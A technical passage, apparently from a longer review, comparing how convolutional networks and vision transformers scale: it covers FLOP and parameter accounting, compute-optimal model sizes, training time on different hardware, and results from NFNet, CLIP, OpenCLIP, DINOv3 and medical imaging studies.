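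In the first stage of a ResNet, a 3×3 convolution with 64 channels on a 56×56 grid has 9 × 64 × 64 = 36,864 weights and uses each one 3,136 times. In the last stage, a 3×3 convolution with 512 channels on a 7×7 grid has 2,359,296 weights and uses each one 49 times. Both need 115.6 million multiply-adds because He and colleagues double the channels whenever the side of the grid halves, which quadruples the number of weights and quarters the number of positions.

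The same formula covers most of a ViT, with k = 1. As Liu and colleagues point out, the linear layers in a transformer's MLP are equivalent to 1×1 convolutions. Unlike a ResNet's grid, a ViT's grid never shrinks. A block of ViT-B has 4 × 768² weights in its attention part and 8 × 768² in its MLP, about 7.1 million in total. With 16×16 patches, the block uses each weight 196 times, once per patch. Comparing and mixing the patches involves no weights and adds 59 million multiply-adds, about 4% more.

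| Layer or block | Weights | Uses of each weight per image | Multiply-adds from weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 convolution, 64 channels, 56×56 grid | 36,864 | 3,136 | 115.6 million |
| 3×3 convolution, 512 channels, 7×7 grid | 2,359,296 | 49 | 115.6 million |
| ViT-B block, 14×14 patches | 7,077,888 | 196 | 1,387 million |

The language-model formula C ≈ 6ND therefore works for a ViT if D is the number of patches rather than images. A ConvNet has no equivalent unit because the number of positions changes from stage to stage.

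As the comparison of ViT-B/32 with ViT-B/16 showed, a ViT's parameter count does not track its compute when the patch size changes. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) lists ViT-B models with patches from 64×64 down to 8×8 pixels, and compute per image rises 84-fold across that range. In published transformers, however, parameters mostly do track compute. *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (2021) reports a correlation between parameters and FLOPs of 0.994 for transformers and 0.772 for ConvNets.

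Papers also differ in how they count FLOPs. Dehghani and colleagues give 17.6 billion for ViT-B/16, half the 35.1 billion in Zhai and colleagues' paper, because they count a multiply-add as one operation rather than two. He and colleagues also count it as one when they give 3.8 billion for ResNet-50. Comparing that figure with Zhai and colleagues' figure for ViT-B/16 therefore overstates the ratio between the two networks' compute by a factor of two.

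### What growth costs

ResNet-50 and its deeper variants use blocks of three convolutions: a 1×1 layer that reduces the number of channels, a 3×3 layer, and a 1×1 layer that restores the number of channels. The formulas above give the parameters and compute that one more such block adds to each stage.

| Stage | Grid | Weights added | Multiply-adds added per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 56×56 | 69,632 | 218 million |
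| Second | 28×28 | 278,528 | 218 million |
| Third | 14×14 | 1,114,112 | 218 million |
| Fourth | 7×7 | 4,456,448 | 218 million |

Adding a block to any stage of ResNet-50 raises the network's compute by about 6%. The block adds 0.3% to the network's 25.6 million parameters if it goes in the first stage and 17% if it goes in the last. In a scaling law based on parameter count N, these would be very different increases in size, although a fixed compute budget would cover the same number of training images in both cases.

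This problem is small in the standard ResNets, where parameter count is a tolerable stand-in for compute at a fixed image size. From ResNet-50 to ResNet-152, almost all the new blocks go into the third stage, where the network uses each weight 196 times, once per position in the 14×14 grid, as ViT-B/16 does. Adding up the layers gives ResNet-152 about 60 million parameters, 2.3 times as many as ResNet-50, for 3.0 times the compute. The average number of multiply-adds per parameter rises from about 150 to 190.

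More parameters at the same compute do not guarantee lower error. In *Fast and Accurate Model Scaling*, Dollár, Singh and Girshick (2021) compared two versions of RegNetY, a ConvNet family with residual blocks, at 4.1 billion multiply-adds per image. They made one by enlarging a smaller network and found the other by random search at the target size. The enlarged network had 36.2 million parameters and an ImageNet error of 18.3%, while the one found by search had 22.4 million parameters and an error of 17.7%. They found that the best networks at this scale had fewer blocks in the last stage, where blocks have the most parameters.

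Their general accounting covers a network whose stages all grow by the same proportion. It includes activations as well as parameters. Activations are the values that the convolutional layers output, which the chip has to write to memory and read back. The table shows four ways to enlarge a network so that it uses four times the compute per image.

| Change | Parameters | Activations |
|---|---|---|
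| Four times the depth | 4 times | 4 times |
| Twice the width | 4 times | 2 times |
| Twice the image side | unchanged | 4 times |
| All three, in equal shares of compute | 2.5 times | 3.2 times |

The last row is close to the recipe behind EfficientNet, a popular ConvNet family from Google whose larger members are deeper and wider and take larger images. *Revisiting ResNets* (Bello, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) lists its members from B0 to B7. Across that range, parameters grow 12-fold, from 5.3 to 66 million, and FLOPs per image grow 93-fold, from 0.8 to 74 billion, so compute per image grows roughly as N^1.8. Widening a network at a fixed image size instead gives an exponent of about 1, as for a ViT.

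### Correcting the optimal split

The formula for the compute-optimal split assumed that training compute is proportional to ND. Gokce and Schrimpf (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, a study of how closely vision networks match primate brains, found that C ≈ 6ND did not hold across architectures and that ConvNet families differed slightly among themselves. They replaced it with

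C = m(ND)^n

and estimated m and n by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of C and ND. Solving for ND gives (C/m)^(1/n), which takes the place of C/k in the earlier formulas:

N* = G·(C/m)^(β/(n(α+β)))

D* = (1/G)·(C/m)^(α/(n(α+β)))

The correction divides both exponents by n, so they add up to 1/n and their ratio is still β to α. If α equals β, an n of 1.25 lowers both from 0.5 to 0.4, and ten times the compute then calls for 2.5 times the parameters and 2.5 times the images. Gokce and Schrimpf's rounded exponents, 0.3 for model size and 0.7 for data, add up to 1, so their n must have been within about 10% of 1 and the correction changed little.

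The correction has a flaw that matters more when n is far from 1. Training a given network on twice as many images takes exactly twice the compute, so D should enter the formula with an exponent of 1, and only N needs adjusting. If compute per image grows as N^q, then C is proportional to N^q·D, and minimizing the loss under that constraint gives

N* ∝ C^(β/(α+qβ))

D* ∝ C^(α/(α+qβ))

This is the same result as Alabdulmohsin and colleagues' s = c/(a + b), with b = qβ. The two corrections agree only if n equals (α + qβ)/(α + β). But the fitted n depends on which runs the researchers chose. If they mostly varied the number of images, n will be close to 1 regardless of q.

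For a family that grows like EfficientNet, with q = 1.8 and α = β, the second correction gives exponents of 0.36 for both quantities. Someone who fitted n = 1 to a data-heavy sweep would instead use 0.5 for both. If their budget then grew tenfold, they would plan a run that needs 25 times the original compute.

A simpler option is to measure size as M, the training FLOPs per input, instead of in parameters, so that C = MD holds exactly. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) took this approach with a residual ConvNet trained to play the video game Starpilot, varying only the network's width and measuring IsoFLOP curves. The best M grew as C^0.44. At ten times the largest compute budget used in the fit, the law overestimated the best size by 31%, but the resulting agent's win rate was only about one percentage point below that of the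 best-sized agent. The method carries over directly to image classification, but the 0.44 exponent can't be assumed to hold there, because a game-playing agent generates its own training data.

The rules N ∝ C^0.4 and M ∝ C^0.4 are nearly the same for a ViT with a fixed patch size, but they lead to different training plans for a ConvNet that grows like EfficientNet. The table shows how much each quantity grows with ten times the compute.

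| Network and reading of the rule | Parameters | Compute per image | Images seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, fixed patch size | 2.5 times | 2.5 times | 4.0 times |
| EfficientNet-style growth, N ∝ C^0.4 | 2.5 times | 5.2 times | 1.9 times |
| EfficientNet-style growth, M ∝ C^0.4 | 1.7 times | 2.5 times | 4.0 times |

Only experiments on ConvNets can show which reading is better, if either is. Measuring size by M at least keeps the budget arithmetic correct, but M does not measure capacity, since two networks with equal M can have very different numbers of parameters. Dehghani and colleagues call comparing capacity across architectures an open research problem.

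### Compute and running time

FLOPs are also an unreliable predictor of training time. Bello and colleagues compared EfficientNet-B6 with ResNet-RS-350, a deep ResNet that they trained with a modern recipe. Both reached 84.0% accuracy on ImageNet after 350 epochs.

| | ResNet-RS-350 | EfficientNet-B6 |
|---|---|---|
| Image side | 256 pixels | 528 pixels |
| Parameters | 164 million | 43 million |
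| FLOPs per image | 69 billion | 38 billion |
| Training memory (TPU-v3) | 7.3 GB | 16.6 GB |
| Time per training step (TPU-v3) | 1.1 s | 3.0 s |
| Time per training step (V100 GPU) | 4.7 s | 15.7 s |

The ResNet needs 1.8 times the FLOPs of EfficientNet-B6 but trains 2.7 times faster on the TPU and 3.3 times faster on the GPU. It has 3.8 times the parameters but uses less than half the memory, because activations take up most of the memory during training. The two models are only about equally accurate. Bello and colleagues estimate that EfficientNet-B6 would gain 0.1 to 0.3 points with the data augmentation they used for the ResNet.

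EfficientNet is slow for its FLOPs because it relies on depthwise convolutions, in which each filter reads a single channel. An ordinary 3×3 convolution with 64 input channels does 576 multiply-adds per output value, while a depthwise one does 9. With so little arithmetic per value, the chip spends much of its time moving data to and from memory while its arithmetic units sit idle. Based on the figures in the table, the TPU performed about five times as many operations per second on the ResNet as on the EfficientNet.

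Dollár and colleagues measured this effect by enlarging EfficientNet-B0 in four ways and timing the results on GPUs. Running time had a correlation of 0.56 with parameters, 0.81 with FLOPs and 0.99 with activations. In another comparison, EfficientNet-B4 needed only 7% more FLOPs than ResNet-50 but had 4.4 times the activations, and it took 19.2 minutes per ImageNet epoch, compared with 3.5 for ResNet-50. EfficientNet-B4 was also more accurate.

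The number of activations does not always predict running time. Barba Roque and Cruz (2026), in *FLOPs vs Real Work*, timed single convolutional layers on an Nvidia RTX 4090 and found that, at equal FLOPs, layers with larger grids and fewer channels often ran faster, even though they output more values. Their clearest example used grids of 2 to 16 positions, where each weight is used in very few calculations after the chip loads it. Dollár and colleagues timed whole networks on large batches of images, which is closer to real training.

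Barba Roque and Cruz also found that running time rose in sudden steps, for instance at 257 and 513 channels, when they increased the number of output channels one at a time. In one experiment, layers with a multiple of four channels ran 17–20% faster than the rest. An existing formula for converting FLOPs into time underestimated most of their measurements, even after they refitted its constants to the new GPU. The training time of a ConvNet is therefore best measured on the intended hardware.

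### Claims of equal compute

The meaning of a claim that a ConvNet matches a ViT "at equal compute" therefore depends on how compute is measured. EfficientNet-B6 reaches the same accuracy as ResNet-RS-350 with 55% of the FLOPs, but ResNet-RS-350 needs only 37% as much TPU time. The choice of measure can also change how ConvNets rank against transformers. In Dehghani and colleagues' comparison, EfficientNets gave the best accuracy for their parameters and FLOPs, but Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to local windows, gave the best accuracy for its speed. ConvNeXt, like EfficientNet, uses depthwise convolutions, so a comparison at equal FLOPs, such as the one Liu and colleagues used to develop it, does not establish equal training time.

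Parameter counts and FLOPs can mislead even when comparing two ViTs. Dehghani and colleagues enlarged a small ViT in two ways, producing a deep version with 48 layers and a wide version with similar parameter counts and FLOPs. The deep version looked clearly better by those two measures. It had no clear advantage in time per image, because a chip must run layers one after another but can process the parts of a wide layer in parallel.

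A fair comparison at equal compute also requires a training schedule that suits the budget. Dehghani and colleagues show the learning curves of a wide ResNet-101 on JFT-300M under a short and a long schedule. The short schedule was ahead early on but ended at a significantly lower accuracy. Comparing a network stopped halfway through a long schedule with one that has finished a short schedule would therefore understate the accuracy the first could reach at that budget.

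Measuring compute in hours instead of FLOPs affects scaling exponents less than head-to-head comparisons. If a family of models performs the same number of operations per second at every size, the switch changes only the constants in its scaling law. Bello and colleagues' TPU timings suggest that this is nearly true of ResNet-RS, whose FLOPs per image grow 28-fold and time per step 30-fold from its smallest to its largest member. For EfficientNet, FLOPs grow 93-fold and time only 67-fold, so an exponent fitted in FLOPs would differ slightly from one fitted in TPU hours.

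## Convolutional networks and vision transformers on web-scale data

The belief that ViTs scale better than ConvNets goes back to a 2020 Google study and a 2021 OpenAI study, both of which compared ViTs with variants of the original ResNet. "Scale better" can mean two things. If a ViT always needs half the compute of a ConvNet to reach the same error, the scaling laws for the two families have the same exponent and differ only by a constant factor. If the ViT's advantage grows with compute, the exponents differ, and a scaling law fitted to one family becomes less accurate for the other as compute increases.

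### The early case for vision transformers

The best-known comparison comes from the paper that introduced the ViT. Dosovitskiy and colleagues pre-trained ViT-L/16 on JFT-300M for 680 TPUv3 core-days and reached 87.76% accuracy on ImageNet. BiT-L, a ResNet-152 with four times the usual width that Google had pre-trained on the same images, reached 87.54% after 9,900 core-days, about 15 times as many. The training recipes also differed, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues caution that the schedule, optimizer and weight decay may affect efficiency as well as the architecture.

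"An Image is Worth 16x16 Words" therefore includes a controlled study on JFT-300M, with seven ResNet runs, six ViT runs and five hybrid runs. In the hybrids, a ResNet-50 processes the image first and passes its output grid to a ViT. Each run lasted 7 or 14 epochs and used the Adam optimizer. The ResNets had the modifications used in BiT (group normalization in place of batch normalization, and standardized filter weights) and ranged from a plain ResNet-50 to a ResNet-200 with three times the usual width. Under these conditions, ViTs needed about 2 to 4 times less compute than ResNets to reach the same average accuracy on five datasets, a much smaller gap than the earlier 15-fold difference.

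The paper lists the accuracy and compute of every run, so readers can check whether the ratio changes with scale. For each ViT, the table gives the estimated compute a ResNet would need to match its ImageNet accuracy, interpolated between the nearest ResNet runs on a logarithmic compute axis. An exaFLOP here is 10^18 operations.

| ViT run | ImageNet accuracy | ViT compute (exaFLOPs) | ResNet compute for the same accuracy | Ratio |
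|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, 7 epochs | 80.7% | 55 | about 100 | 1.8 |
| ViT-L/32, 7 epochs | 84.4% | 196 | about 450 | 2.3 |
| ViT-B/16, 7 epochs | 84.2% | 224 | about 420 | 1.9 |
| ViT-L/16, 7 epochs | 86.3% | 783 | about 1,800 | 2.3 |
| ViT-L/16, 14 epochs | 87.1% | 1,567 | about 3,100 | 2.0 |

The ratio stays near 2 while ViT compute grows 28-fold, so the two families appear to scale on ImageNet with similar exponents but different constants. This is a rough estimate from a handful of runs, but it doesn't support the idea that ResNets fall further behind as the compute budget grows.

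ResNets do worse against ViTs on the smaller transfer datasets. On CIFAR-100, the ratio is about 3 for the smallest ViT, and the largest ResNet needed about 4 times the compute of a ViT with nearly the same accuracy. On Oxford Flowers, even the smallest ViT (99.27%) beat the largest ResNet (99.04%). But scores this close to 100% are sensitive to the training recipe. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues pre-trained a double-width ResNet-152 with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead of Adam, its Flowers score rose from 98.62% to 99.32%, while its ImageNet score fell from 84.97% to 84.37%. They chose Adam because it gave ResNets the better average score.

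Hybrids outperformed pure ViTs at smaller compute budgets, but not at the largest. A ResNet-50 feeding a ViT-B/32 reached 84.9% on ImageNet with 106 exaFLOPs, about half the compute that pure ViTs needed for slightly lower accuracy. The largest hybrid and ViT-L/16 both reached 87.12%, but the hybrid used 6% more compute. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found this surprising because they had expected local processing of the image to help a ViT of any size.

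OpenAI's CLIP gave a second comparison on different data. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained five ResNets and three ViTs as CLIP image encoders, each for 32 epochs on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the internet. The three largest ResNets used approximately 4, 16 and 64 times the compute of a ResNet-50, with the increase divided equally among width, depth and image resolution. Across the five ResNets, the average zero-shot error (on datasets that CLIP had not trained on) followed a straight line on logarithmic axes over a 44-fold range of compute. This is early evidence that ResNets trained on web data also follow a power law.

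Radford and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to the encoders' outputs and judged the ViTs about 3 times more compute-efficient than the ResNets. The training times are consistent with this. The largest ResNet took 18 days on 592 V100 GPUs, or about 10,700 GPU-days, while the largest ViT took 12 days on 256, or about 3,100. The best CLIP model was a version of that ViT. The comparison was somewhat uneven in both directions. Radford and colleagues tuned the initial training settings on a ResNet-50 and adapted them to larger models by rules of thumb. They also replaced the ResNet's final averaging step with an attention layer, so these encoders were not pure ConvNets.

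Neither study shows how best to divide compute between model size and training length, because extra compute went mostly into larger models. All the CLIP encoders saw the same number of images, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues tried only two training lengths.

Both studies also used a modified ConvNet design from 2015, although a stronger one was already available. By 2021, NFNet-F4+, a pure ConvNet, had outperformed the original ViT with less training time. *CoAtNet* lists NFNet-F4+, pre-trained on JFT-300M, at 89.2% on ImageNet after 1,860 TPUv3 core-days, compared with 88.55% after 2,500 core-days for ViT-H/14, Dosovitskiy and colleagues' largest model. One version of CoAtNet, which combines convolution and attention, almost matched NFNet-F4+ with half the training time, and a larger version reached 89.77% with about the same training time as NFNet-F4+.

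### NFNets on four billion images

Two years later, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that there was surprisingly little evidence that ViTs scale better than ConvNets, because many papers compared ViTs with weak ConvNets and the strongest ViTs had far larger training budgets than any ConvNet. In their own experiments, they kept the 2021 NFNet architecture and training procedure and changed only simple settings such as the learning rate and the number of epochs.

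The study covers six networks. Depth doubles from F0 to F1, from F1 to F3, and from F3 to F7. F3+ and F7+ have the same depths as F3 and F7 but are wider. Smith and colleagues trained each network on JFT-4B, whose labels cover 30,000 classes, for between 0.25 and 8 epochs. The runs took between 400 and 110,000 TPU-v4 core-hours. After each run, they measured the loss on 130,000 held-out images.

The design avoids several problems that affected earlier scaling studies. The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each training length and used a cosine decay over the full run, so no result comes from a network stopped partway through a longer schedule. Training images were always 224 pixels on a side, whereas *CoAtNet* lists the original NFNets at 416 pixels for F3 and 544 for F5. With the image size fixed, parameters and compute per image grow almost in proportion, so either can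 measure model size here.

The held-out loss of the best runs fell along a straight line on logarithmic axes as compute grew, a result Smith and colleagues compare with the scaling laws for language models. The basic form of the law, a power law between loss and compute, therefore holds for a ConvNet at the scale of the large ViT studies. The results don't show the flattening that Zhai and colleagues fitted for ViTs, but Zhai and colleagues measured downstream error on ImageNet, which has a different floor from the loss on JFT. The ConvNet's loss could also still level off with more compute than these runs used.

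However, the paper doesn't give the line's slope, so readers can't compare the exponent relating loss to compute with the ViT value of about 0.35. That comparison would have been the most direct test of whether ViTs scale better.

The best learning rate was predictable. For short runs, it was about 1.6 for NFNets of all sizes. It fell as runs grew longer, and fell faster for large models. Smith and colleagues tried values a factor of 2 apart and report that two trials are usually enough if one assumes that the best value declines slowly with both model size and training length. This would help anyone fitting a new scaling law for a ConvNet, because the learning-rate search multiplies the number of runs. The value of 1.6 applies to SGD with momentum, adaptive gradient clipping and batches of 4,096 images, and there is no reason to expect it to suit another recipe.

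### The split between model size and training length

As the budget grew, both the best model size and the best number of epochs increased. Smith and colleagues summarize the pattern as a "reliable rule of thumb": scale the model size and the number of epochs at the same rate. The number of images seen, D, is the number of epochs times the size of the dataset, so D and the model size N grow by equal factors. With compute proportional to ND, each must then grow as the square root of compute:

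N ∝ C^0.5, D ∝ C^0.5

Hoffmann and colleagues found the same split for language models. For ViTs, the SoViT study found that the best parameter count N and number of training images D grow with compute C as N ∝ C^0.4 and D ∝ C^0.6. Under the ViT rule, if the best network for some budget has 100 million parameters and sees 1 billion images, the best network for a budget 100 times larger has about 630 million parameters and sees about 16 billion images.

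| Rule | Growth in parameters | Growth in images seen | New model | New training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet, C^0.5 | 10 times | 10 times | 1 billion parameters | 10 billion images |
| ViT, C^0.4 | 6.3 times | 15.8 times | 630 million parameters | 15.8 billion images |

If the NFNet rule is exactly right, applying the ViT rule to an NFNet would therefore make the model about 1.6 times too small after a 100-fold increase in compute. This error would probably matter little. If the loss fell with both model size and data at an exponent of 0.35, close to the values Besiroglu and colleagues fitted for language models, the undersized model would need only about 8% more compute to reach the same loss. The error would grow with further extrapolation.

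The study also probably cannot distinguish an exponent of 0.5 from one of 0.4. Over the full 275-fold range of compute, the best model would grow 16.6-fold with an exponent of 0.5 and 9.5-fold with an exponent of 0.4. That is a 1.75-fold difference, smaller than the doubling in depth from F0 to F1, F1 to F3 or F3 to F7. Smith and colleagues fitted no exponent and gave no error bars, so "the same rate" is best read as "roughly the same rate". The ViT value is also uncertain, because it depends partly on the decision to divide growth equally among three dimensions.

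Measurement problems add to the uncertainty. Smith and colleagues estimated the compute of each run by eye from the typical number of training steps per second. Their data-loading system also did not guarantee that every image appeared once per epoch after an interruption, so a run that restarted several times may have seen some images too rarely. They suspect that this is why some networks did worse than expected and why the curve for F7+ is not smooth. F7+ is the largest model, so it has the most influence on any estimate of how fast the optimum grows.

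The two rules also come from different training regimes. The shortest NFNet run, a quarter of an epoch, covered 1 billion images, while no run in the SoViT sweeps exceeded 600 million. Above roughly 5,000 TPU-v4 core-hours, the best NFNet runs took more than one epoch and so repeated images. If networks learn less from repeated images than from new ones, longer training helps less at high budgets, and the best split of compute between model size and training length shifts towards larger models. This would raise the measured exponent for model size, so with unlimited images the NFNet exponent might be somewhat lower and closer to the ViT one. The effect is probably small at 8 epochs or fewer, given that SoViT-400m/14 did well after about 13.

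Finally, the NFNet rule minimizes loss on JFT, while the ViT rule minimizes 10-shot error on ImageNet. The choice of metric can shift an exponent by as much as the difference between the two rules' exponents. In next-pixel experiments with the same architecture and data, Yan and colleagues found that the best model size at 64×64 pixels grew as C^0.66 when they judged the networks by classification accuracy, but as C^0.57 by the quality of generated images. At 16×16 pixels, the exponents were almost the same, at 0.46 and 0.45.

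For NFNets, too, the best model depended on the metric. Smith and colleagues found that the network with the lowest loss on JFT was not always the best one after fine-tuning on ImageNet. At a fixed pre-training budget, fine-tuning consistently favoured slightly larger models trained for slightly fewer epochs, which they attribute to larger models having more capacity to adapt to a new task. In some cases, a slightly higher learning rate in pre-training also helped. They don't report how much larger the best model for fine-tuning is, or whether the difference changes with the budget. If it is larger by the same factor at every budget, the exponent relating the best model size to compute stays the same.

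Together, these results support increasing the size of both ConvNets and ViTs with the amount of training, at broadly similar rates. They don't establish that the ConvNet's exponent is higher.

### Accuracy at comparable compute

Smith and colleagues then fine-tuned the NFNets on ImageNet for 50 epochs at a resolution of 384 pixels and tested them at 480. Accuracy rose consistently with pre-training compute. NFNet-F7+ reached 90.3% after 8 epochs of pre-training on JFT-4B. Repeated augmentation, which puts several altered copies of each image into a batch, raised this to 90.4% without additional compute. The best published accuracy for an NFNet trained on ImageNet alone was 86.8%, so web-scale pre-training greatly improves a ConvNet's accuracy.

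The accuracies of the three ViTs used for comparison come from the papers that introduced those models. Their training times on a TPU-v4 are estimates based on the measured speed of the ViT code on that hardware.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Pre-training, TPU-v4 core-hours | Pre-training, TPU-v3 core-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | 90.3% (90.4% with repeated augmentation) | 110,000 | about 250,000 |
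| ViT-g/14 | 90.2% | 120,000 | 210,000 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | 90.3% | 130,000 | 230,000 |
| ViT-G/14 | 90.45% | 280,000 | over 500,000 |

The paper lists the compute for NFNet-F7+ as "250 TPU-v3 core hours", evidently a misprint for 250,000. The run took 110,000 core-hours on TPU-v4, whose cores have only about twice the theoretical speed of TPU-v3 cores.

Which network takes the least time depends on the chip. On the TPU-v4, for which Smith and colleagues had optimized their NFNets, F7+ takes 8% less time than ViT-g/14 and 15% less than SoViT-400m/14. On the TPU-v3, it takes 19% more time than ViT-g/14 and 9% more than SoViT-400m/14. Differences of this size are weak evidence about the architectures, and "comparable compute" is a fair description.

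In the 2020 study, ResNets needed about twice as much compute as ViTs. NFNets most likely reach parity because they are better ConvNets than the modified ResNets in that study. NFNet-F4+ had already outperformed ViT-H/14 in 2021. Training may also have contributed, since Smith and colleagues tuned the learning rate for every training length and fine-tuned with sharpness-aware minimization, a method for finding solutions where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. Both results can be right if improvements in design mainly change the constant in a scaling law. A ResNet-50 and its close relatives would then still need about twice the compute of a ViT on ImageNet, even though the best ConvNets need no more than a ViT.

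The match at 90% accuracy is limited evidence about scaling. ViT-G/14 used about 2.5 times the TPU-v4 time of NFNet-F7+ and gained at most 0.15 percentage points, so ImageNet barely distinguishes between networks in this range, and a family with a slightly worse scaling exponent could still match the other's accuracy. The NFNets were also trained on a larger dataset than the ViTs (JFT-4B rather than JFT-3B). The published comparison covers only ImageNet, but the early ResNets had lagged furthest behind on other datasets.

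Smith and colleagues conclude that compute and data matter most for any sensibly designed model. They see "no strong evidence" that pre-trained ViTs outperform pre-trained ConvNets in a fair evaluation, though they accept that ViTs may have practical advantages, such as using similar components for images and text. Their results justify the claim that strong evidence is lacking, but showing that the two architectures scale equally well would require training both families on the same data and fitting exponents for each.

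### ConvNeXt with image–caption data

No later study has repeated the NFNet experiment with a full range of model sizes and training lengths, but several groups have since trained large ConvNets, usually ConvNeXts, alongside ViTs. Liu and colleagues had designed ConvNeXt partly because comparisons of whole systems mix the effects of architecture and training procedure.

The largest public example with an image encoder trained from scratch comes from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP. ATYUN's *CLIP convnext xxlarge laion2B s34B b82K augreg* describes a ConvNeXt with 847 million parameters, trained on LAION-2B, a public set of about 2 billion images with English captions. Three versions reached 79.1%, 79.3% and 79.4% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. The aim was to build a convolutional encoder that performs between ViT-g and ViT-G.

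For OpenCLIP's ViTs trained on the same dataset, *LARGE SCALE OPENCLIP* (Beaumont, 2022) reports 78.0% accuracy with ViT-H/14, and *REACHING 80% ZERO-SHOT ACCURACY WITH OPENCLIP* (Wortsman, 2023) reports 80.1% with ViT-G/14. The ConvNeXt needs 198 billion multiply-adds per image, compared with roughly 165 billion for ViT-H/14 and 470 billion for ViT-G/14, counting each ViT weight once per patch. The ConvNeXt is between the two ViTs in both compute and accuracy, and its accuracy is, if anything, a little higher than its compute would suggest.

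This comparison is loose because the ConvNeXt took 256-pixel images and its training ended with a separate phase that used larger batches, a higher learning rate and stronger augmentation. The best version averages the weights from before and after that phase. The result still agrees with the NFNet study, despite coming from public data and a different training objective, and it gives no sign that a ConvNet of this size has stopped improving.

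However, it does not provide an exponent for ConvNets. *Reproducible Scaling Laws for Contrastive Language Image Learning* (2023) fitted power laws between zero-shot error and training compute for OpenCLIP models, all of them ViTs. The exponent was 0.11 for models trained on LAION and 0.16 for those trained on OpenAI's private captions. As with the ViTs on JFT and ImageNet-21k, the exponent changed with the dataset, so a ConvNet exponent would be comparable only if it came from the same data.

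Large convolutional encoders remain rare. *Unlocking Pretrained Vision Transformers for Time Series Classification* (2025) compared its ViTs with OpenCLIP's ConvNeXt, the only large convolutional encoder found among the pre-training methods under study. The paper converted time series into images and classified them using features from a middle layer of each network. The ConvNeXt features gave 82.1% accuracy, against 81.6% for ViT-H/14. The task is far from ordinary image recognition, but the result suggests that the ConvNet's features transfer at least as well as the ViT's.

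### Distilled ConvNets in DINOv3

The ConvNeXt models released with DINOv3, Meta's family of self-supervised image models, are newer and more widely useful, but they are much less informative about scaling because none of them was trained from scratch. *DINOv3* (2025) describes how Meta trained a ViT with 6.7 billion parameters on about 1.7 billion web images, then distilled it into smaller ViTs and four ConvNeXts by training them to reproduce its outputs.

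ConvNeXt-Base and ViT-B are close enough in size to compare directly. *DINOv3* gives their compute at 512×512 pixels as 81 billion and 216 billion operations per image. Adding up the layers shows that the ConvNeXt figure counts a multiply-add as one operation and the ViT figure counts it as two, so the ConvNet appears to need much less compute relative to the ViT than it does. The table puts both in the same unit.

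| | ConvNeXt-Base | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 89 million | 86 million |
| FLOPs per image at 512×512 | about 160 billion | 216 billion |
| ImageNet with corrected labels | 89.2% | 89.3% |
| ImageNet-R (drawings and other renditions) | 78.2% | 76.7% |
| ObjectNet (objects in unusual positions) | 61.3% | 64.1% |
| Segmentation on ADE20k (overlap score) | 46.3 | 51.8 |

The ConvNet roughly matches the ViT on classification with a quarter less compute, but the ViT is clearly better at segmentation. These scores come from frozen networks with only a simple classifier trained on top. The training method matters far more than the architecture. An ordinary ConvNeXt-Base trained with ImageNet-22k labels scored only 26.5 on the same segmentation test, nearly 20 points below the distilled version.

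Distillation obscures how a ConvNet's accuracy scales with data and compute. The ConvNeXt learns from a ViT that has already been trained on the web images, so the results don't show how much data a ConvNet would need to reach the same accuracy by itself. Most of the compute went into the teacher, which the student's size and training length don't reflect. Distilling from a ViT may also give ViT students an advantage, especially for the features of individual patches. These models do show that a ConvNet of moderate size can represent most of what a very large ViT has learned, which is useful to someone who needs a ConvNet and can start from published weights.

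### A ConvNet that gained little from size

The clearest recent evidence against equal scaling comes from medical imaging. In *nnFoundation*, Harsy, Wald and colleagues (2026) pre-trained a ConvNet and a ViT on 2.1 million three-dimensional CT, MRI and PET scans. The ConvNet is related to ResNet because its encoder consists of residual blocks. They trained both networks from scratch by masked autoencoding, in which most of a scan's volume is hidden and the network learns to reconstruct it.

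Harsy and colleagues trained two sizes of each architecture for 625,000 steps with the same batch size. Results improved substantially when the ViT grew from 205 million to 674 million parameters, but not consistently when the ConvNet grew from 102 million to 696 million. The larger ConvNet was better only on the two detection tasks, where results varied considerably between runs. Larger batches did not help the ConvNet either. The final ConvNet therefore has 102 million parameters. It took about 500 GPU-hours to train, compared with 12,500 for the final ViT.

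This contradicts the NFNet pattern, in which the best model size consistently grew with the budget. The training objective may be the reason. *ConvNeXt V2* (2023) notes that mask-based training can be difficult for ConvNets, and it redesigned the network and the training method together to address this. One change was to use sparse convolutions, which process only the visible parts of the image, because ordinary convolutions also slide over the blank regions. NFNets learned from labels and OpenCLIP's ConvNeXt from captions, so neither had this problem. The medical study's size comparison also covered only two sizes per architecture and one training length, so it can't show whether the larger ConvNet would have outperformed the smaller one with longer training.

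Of the two final networks, the small ConvNet was better at segmentation, with the best average result across 34 medical datasets. The ViT was better at classification and at retrieving similar scans. In DINOv3, however, the ViT was better at segmentation. The results may differ because the medical networks were fine-tuned for each segmentation task, while the DINOv3 networks were frozen. A ranking of the two architectures on one task does not carry over to another.

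*LeJEPA* (2025) trained both architectures from scratch on ImageNet with a self-supervised method that predicts the features of an image rather than its missing pixels. A ConvNeXt V2 with 0.6 billion parameters reached 78.5% accuracy with a linear classifier, and a ViT-Large with 0.3 billion reached 77.1%. This does not test scaling, because the ConvNet is twice as large and the dataset is small. But it shows that a large ConvNet can learn well without labels, so the flat result in the medical study is more likely due to masked autoencoding or the scans themselves than to a general limit on ConvNets.

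## The best ResNet size for ImageNet-sized datasets

The C^0.5 rule for NFNets and the C^0.4 rule for ViTs both come from datasets of billions of images, where a network rarely trains on the same image more than a few times. Most people who train a ResNet use about a million images and repeat them dozens of times. After the first epoch, they can use more compute to train a larger network or to repeat the images more times, but not to train on new images.

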